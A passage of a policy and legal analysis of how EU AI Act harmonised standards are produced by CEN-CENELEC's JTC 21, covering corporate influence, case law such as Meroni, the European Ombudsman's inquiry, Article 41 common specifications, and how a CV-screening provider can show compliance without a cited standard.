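Until now, harmonised standards have mostly dealt with health and safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use them to attest compliance with fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure how fast a fabric burns, and people will accept the result even if they disagree about other things. But rights often conflict with one another or with other legitimate interests, and courts weigh them case by case. Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC asked how anyone can technically translate human rights into standards.

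*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, concluded that the standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret rights. CEN and CENELEC have since brought in more rights experts, including people from Equinet, the network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. This helps with expertise but does less for legitimacy, because the experts are still not accountable to an electorate.

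Product safety also involves value judgements, such as how much risk of choking is tolerable in a toy. But safety standards usually pursue an aim that nearly everyone shares, while the two versions of the hiring tool distribute jobs differently between men and women. Still, much of what protects a right is technical. Nobody can prove discrimination without adequate logs, test data and records, and engineers know how to specify these.

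The difficulty of the task is also a reason for rights groups to take part. Standards will be written with or without them, and would give companies the same presumption of conformity either way. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, shows that participation can matter. Some participants pushed for it to serve as the quality management standard under the Act. However, it defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people. One expert on both the European and the international committee warned that this definition would let companies balance profit against human rights, and the Commission also objected to it. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, departed from it where necessary and produced EN 18286 instead, with a delay of more than a year.

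Yeung and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, propose that standards bodies keep the standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications, made through a more open process, where a provider's interests conflict directly with other people's or the subject attracts serious political debate. This is the best of the proposals because it puts a politically accountable body in charge of the contested choices. But the line is hard to draw, because one bias standard may contain both a formula for sample size and a judgement about fairness. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria.

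### The objection that companies dominate

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others described as involved, and checked sources such as speaker profiles. It found 143 people:

- 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55%.
- 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%).
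- 13 came from civil society (9%).

Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, with four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four.

The count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, companies and consultancies could have made up between 39% and 68% of members, depending on who the other 57 were. There is also reason to suspect bias in the self-reporting, since consultants have a commercial incentive to advertise their place on the committee, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect it.

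JTC 21 ran its own survey from March 2025. According to the European Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This survey and Corporate Europe Observatory's count could both be right if the survey classed consultants as independents, because companies alone made up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. Outsiders cannot check the categories because the results are on the standards bodies' internal platform. The Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry was still the majority.

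Headcounts also understate corporate influence. National bodies hold the votes, and a multinational can join several of them. An anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who raised similar points turned out to have "the same line manager". Companies are well represented in the national committees that publish their membership. Industry held 30 of 52 places in the Netherlands, while civil society held two of 89 in the United Kingdom. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but a head of delegation can influence how the committee reaches that position.

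Besides lacking a vote, the EU-funded civil society groups have far less money. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the ETUC. This total of about €4.2 million covers their work on all standards, not only those for AI.

The Commission defends industry's role on the ground that companies know how AI systems work and will have to apply the standards. Consensus gives the smaller groups some protection, because a working group is supposed to resolve objections instead of outvoting them. These groups also hold useful positions. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. On CEN-CENELEC's website, ANEC reports that it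 contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements to protect consumers. The short account does not name a clause that changed as a result, so it is better evidence of access than of influence.

This evidence supports the claim that large companies have an advantage in standard-setting, but not that they have captured it. They can draw on more people, time and votes than anyone else, yet the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that they can still lose. In that case, the Commission could point to a conflict with the text of the Act. There may be no such text to settle a choice between two lawful measures of fairness, and the best-resourced participants are then more likely to get their way.

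### What EU law allows

The oldest limit on delegating powers comes from *Meroni* (9/56), decided in 1958. The High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap. An Italian steelmaker challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervises their use, but not a discretion wide enough to make policy. In 2014 the Court upheld an EU agency's power to restrict short selling because the law set tight conditions on it (C-270/12), but that agency was a public body rather than a private association.

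Defenders of harmonised standards answer that *Meroni* doesn't apply, or that the system satisfies it, because CEN and CENELEC write a voluntary document and only the Commission can give it legal effect. This argument is convincing for a standard on log formats but weaker for one on fairness measures. The Commission has told the European Ombudsman that, once a standard fits the law and followed the proper procedure, the Commission is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on ...". If Version A and Version B both fit Article 10, then by the Commission's account the choice between them belongs to the standards bodies. That looks like the kind of discretion at issue in *Meroni*, although no EU court has yet tested an AI standard against it.

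*James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, arose from a building in Dublin whose floors cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law. It relied on the Commission's control over the standardisation process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind a national court deciding whether goods were fit for purpose under ordinary sales law.

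For AI, this means that EU judges can interpret a cited standard. It also suggests that an employer who buys a defective hiring tool may have a claim against the seller even if the tool meets every standard. The judgment does not settle whether a rejected applicant can challenge the content of a standard, or how closely the Commission must examine the value judgements in a standard before citing it.

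In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), decided in March 2024, two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court annulled the refusal, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that governs them. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards.

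The Commission reads the judgment as covering standards only once they are cited. On that reading, EN 18286 qualified in October 2026, and anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a copy. The bias draft does not qualify yet. The judgment also leaves open whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out. This gap matters for AI because someone who sees only the finished text can't tell who argued for a given fairness measure or why it was chosen.

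### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took the question of openness to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions (case 1974/2025/MIK). It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the process that produces them must meet the requirements of lawmaking. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

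The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she objected to the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it", which she found hard to reconcile with the case law. She put 13 questions to the Commission.

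The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the finished standards, but maintained that drafting was the job of the standards bodies. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explained the law to the drafters but wrote none of the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope.

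The Commission rejected the expert-group model because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good argument against copying the whole model, but not against the milder request to publish which organisation each expert works for. The Commission replied that it did not hold that information, since the standards bodies' platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also claimed not to receive agendas and minutes directly, although some of its officials have access to the platform where the standards bodies keep them. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

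In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho praised the Commission's cooperation but asked for a meeting about what legal means it had to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman made her decision on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that the standards underwent a meaningful review of substance before approval, and that the Commission was working to bring in more civil society groups. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

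The finding is a success for the Commission, particularly on the quality of its review. But the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, and an Ombudsman has no power to rule on whether a private committee should choose between measures of fairness, or whether *Meroni* permits it. Her suggestions are not binding. They are also addressed to the Commission, so greater openness in JTC 21 depends on how hard the Commission is willing to press CEN and CENELEC while it waits for their overdue standards.

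## What a provider can do where no standard has been cited

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, instead of waiting indefinitely for the standards bodies. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Until a standard or specification covers a requirement, the provider has to prove compliance in its own way.

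### How Article 41 works

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page sets two conditions, and both must hold. The first is that the Commission has requested a harmonised standard and the request has failed in one of four ways:

- No European standards organisation accepted it.
- The standards organisations missed the deadline.
- The standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".
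- The standards do not comply with the request.

The second condition is that the Commission has not cited a standard covering the requirements and that no citation is expected "within a reasonable period". This limits when the Commission can rely on the fundamental rights ground. If it cites a bias standard and later decides that the standard protects people too weakly, it would have to withdraw the citation before replacing the standard with its own rules.

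When the Commission considers the conditions met, it proceeds as follows:

1. It informs the committee of member state representatives that deals with standardisation.
2. It drafts the specifications and consults the Act's advisory forum, which brings together companies, civil society and academics. CEN and CENELEC are permanent members, so they would comment on rules meant to fill the gap they had left. The forum is now working: it held its second meeting on 16 November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.
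3. It puts the draft to a vote of national representatives. Approval takes at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, and the same majority against blocks the draft. If neither side reaches that majority, the Commission can usually go ahead, but not if the act concerns the protection of human health or safety.

A system that conforms to all or part of the common specifications is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The specifications are not strictly mandatory, but they set a minimum, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements "to a level at least equivalent". A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard has no such duty and only has to show that it complies with the law.

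If the Commission later cites a standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the matching parts of the specifications. A member state that finds a specification inadequate can ask the Commission to amend it.

### Whether the conditions are met in December 2026

The first condition is met for every outstanding standard because the deadline in the Commission's request, 31 August 2025, has passed. The second condition is harder to judge. It is better applied to each requirement separately, as the repeal rule is, although one could argue that EN 18286 already blocks Article 41 because the Commission has cited it and it covers one sentence of Section 2. The table treats each requirement separately and assumes that other standards move from enquiry to citation at the same pace as EN 18286.

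| Requirement | Outlook for a citation | Could the Commission act now? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | No public enquiry known | Probably |
| Data (10) | Bias: October or November 2027. Datasets: no public enquiry known | Arguably for bias, probably for datasets |
| Technical documentation (11) | One sentence covered; the rest depends on other standards | Arguably, for the rest |
| Logging (12) | May to September 2027 | No |
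| Transparency (13) and human oversight (14) | No public enquiry known | Probably |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | No public enquiry known | Probably |

Article 41 offers nothing for quality management, because Article 17 lies outside Section 2.

A missed deadline therefore does not justify common specifications while a draft is moving steadily towards citation, as the one on logging is. The Act does not define the "reasonable period" for citation. A sensible limit would leave providers enough time to apply a standard before the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027. By that measure, even the bias standard would come too late. But under a recital, common specifications are an exceptional fallback, and the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay, which is the explanation JTC 21's secretariat gives. The Commission could lawfully adopt common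 specifications for several requirements, but a provider cannot make it do so, because Article 41 uses the word "may".

The Commission is not known to have begun any common specifications for AI. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that officials had told EU lawmakers the Commission was not considering them. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which relies on documents seen by the news site Euractiv, the Commission planned non-binding guidelines instead. These would set out what the Commission expects of a provider but would not shift the burden of proof. The legislature has not ruled out common specifications, since a recital of the European Union's 2026 Omnibus lists them among the tools whose timely availability matters.

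### Would a new standardisation law change the conditions?

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The new regulation would set clearer deadlines and treat common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure" (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). It would also let interim deliverables support conformity while the full standard is in preparation. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four.

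Article 41's conditions are in the AI Act, so replacing Regulation 1025/2012 would leave them in place unless the new law also amended the Act. The plan for interim deliverables could matter more, because a provider might then get some legal benefit from an unfinished standard, but it will probably come too late for the start of the Annex III rules. Parliament and Council still have to examine the proposal, and Regulation 1025/2012 took almost 17 months from proposal to adoption. At that speed, the new law would be adopted in March 2028.

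The European Commission's earlier *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would add common specifications to other laws, including those on machinery and batteries, but the AI Act is not among them, so the proposal does not help providers either.

### What happened with medical devices

The EU's 2017 regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) also allow the Commission to adopt common specifications where standards are missing or insufficient, or where public health requires it. The Commission does not have to show that anyone missed a deadline.

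In July 2022 the Commission used this power for the highest-risk diagnostics, including tests for HIV and hepatitis, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107. A manufacturer of a first-line HIV antibody test must try it on at least 5,000 blood donors and reach a specificity of at least 99.5%, which allows up to five false positives for every 1,000 uninfected people. So the Commission can set numerical limits of the kind that the draft AI standard on bias seems to avoid. Limits for HIV tests were much easier to set, though, because the EU had had specifications for these tests since 2002 and a laboratory can establish who is infected, but not which job applicants are qualified.

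The other main example is less encouraging, because the Commission adopted the specifications a year and a half late. The device regulation also covers some products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers, and it required the Commission to adopt specifications for them. The legislature had already extended the deadline by a year, to May 2021, but the Commission did not adopt them until December 2022. If it started work on specifications for AI in January 2027 and took as long as it has with some devices, they could arrive after the standards.

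### Should the Commission write the rules?

Accountability is the main reason to prefer common specifications. As their author, the Commission would answer for their content, and a court could review them like any other EU act. The Commission's committees must publish their agendas, voting results and draft acts, whereas the European Ombudsman could only encourage the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw therefore favour common specifications for politically contested subjects. Slow standard-setting is another reason. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* notes that the Commission counts it among the ten worst barriers in the single market. A credible threat by the Commission to write the rules itself could make the standards bodies work faster, even if it never did so.

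Industry groups mostly disagree. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) and others warned in a joint statement that the Commission's plans for other product laws would create a "parallel structure" and weaken the partnership between public authorities and industry. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, wants the Commission's experts to join the standards committees instead of writing specifications. In *Revision of EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), ECIS, another industry group, expects too little transparency and a "likely disconnect from international standardisation".

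The concern about international standards is well founded. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade authority Kommerskollegium, points out that World Trade Organization rules require countries to base technical regulations on international standards. It adds that the EU might not be free to publish specifications that build on ISO/IEC texts, because those texts are copyrighted. The Commission would then have to leave them out, which would weaken the link to international standards, or find a way to pay for them. The transparency objection is much weaker, given how little the public can learn about JTC 21.

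Companies know how AI systems fail in practice, and a specification written without them could demand tests that do not work. But the Commission says that JTC 21 has too few experts, and to write a specification it would have to recruit from the same small group, which could slow the remaining drafts. The environmental group ECOS (2025) accepts alternative routes only if they are inclusive and serve as a fallback, which is a reasonable position for AI as well. The Commission should let JTC 21 finish the logging standard, and start work on specifications for human oversight or datasets if those drafts have not reached public enquiry by the spring of 2027.

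### Complying without a standard

A provider may always use its own technical solution. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Under point 7, a provider that has not applied cited standards must describe in detail how it meets the requirements of Section 2 and list any other standards or technical specifications it has used, while one that has applied cited standards lists them. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, must meet the same requirements but may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce.

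ISO/IEC 42001 can go on that list of other standards, although it gives no presumption of conformity. A company already certified to it can reuse much of the work, such as its records of who is responsible for what, but one starting from nothing would do better with EN 18286.

Article 42 contains separate presumptions that do not depend on harmonised standards:

- A system trained and tested on data that reflect the specific setting in which it will be used is presumed to meet Article 10(4), which requires data suited to that setting. The rest of Article 10, including the checks for bias, still needs proof.
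- A system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it.
- Since the 2026 Omnibus, a system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and satisfies the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law also counts as meeting that part of Article 15.

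The last of these could help many software companies, because they may have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act anyway. It does not help with accuracy or robustness.

Providers of general-purpose AI models can rely on a code of practice to show compliance if the Commission assesses the code as adequate. Codes give no presumption of conformity, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve them by implementing act. Common specifications are not currently available for these models because the Commission's request to the standards bodies covers only high-risk systems. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on such a model cannot use the code of practice to show that the tool complies.

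### A CV-screening provider in autumn 2027

Suppose it is October 2027, and the Commission has neither cited a standard on risk management nor adopted common specifications. The CV-screening provider plans to launch a new tool in January 2028.

If the provider lawfully sells the first unit before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Relying on this is risky for a company that expects to keep improving its product, and cautious employers may not want to buy it.

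For the January launch, the provider should document the following under Article 9:

- **The risks.** The tool might rank people with career breaks lower, which would affect more women than men. The list must include foreseeable misuse, such as an employer who rejects everyone below a certain rank without reading their CVs.
- **Their likelihood and severity**, with the evidence behind each estimate.
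- **The measures taken.** The provider might stop the tool from using the length of a career break, and it must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **The tests.** Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider should record why it chose a particular measure of fairness and how large a gap it tolerates.
- **The plan for updates.** Complaints and results from real use must feed back into the analysis. The Commission has to publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring after sale by 2 September 2027, so the provider should have one to work from.
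- **The point 7 description**, which sets out the whole solution and names every standard or draft the provider has used, with its version and date.

If the tool relies on another company's model, the provider also needs a written agreement that gives it the information and technical access to do this work.

Following the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, would give the provider a sensible structure and some useful evidence. Under the Act, compliance is judged in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A draft that many national experts have worked on is some evidence of that, and stronger evidence once it has been through public enquiry. But following the draft does not shift the burden of proof, and the text may still change a great deal, as the cybersecurity draft did after the Commission criticised it. The provider should therefore check each clause against Article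 9 and be ready to defend its choices without mentioning the draft.

Suppose the Commission cites the finished standard in the spring of 2028. The provider can keep its own solution, but if it wants the presumption of conformity, it has to compare its process with the published text, close any gaps and update its documentation. It should make the comparison even if it doesn't want the presumption, because an authority will probably judge its solution against the standard and ask it to explain any shortfall.

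Common specifications would leave the provider less choice, because it would have to conform to them or justify an equivalent solution. Article 41 sets no transition period, but the Commission could include one in the specifications, as it did for diagnostics, where manufacturers had two years to adapt. If the Commission later cited a standard and repealed the specifications, the provider would lose the presumption of conformity they gave and would have to check its system against the standard to regain it.
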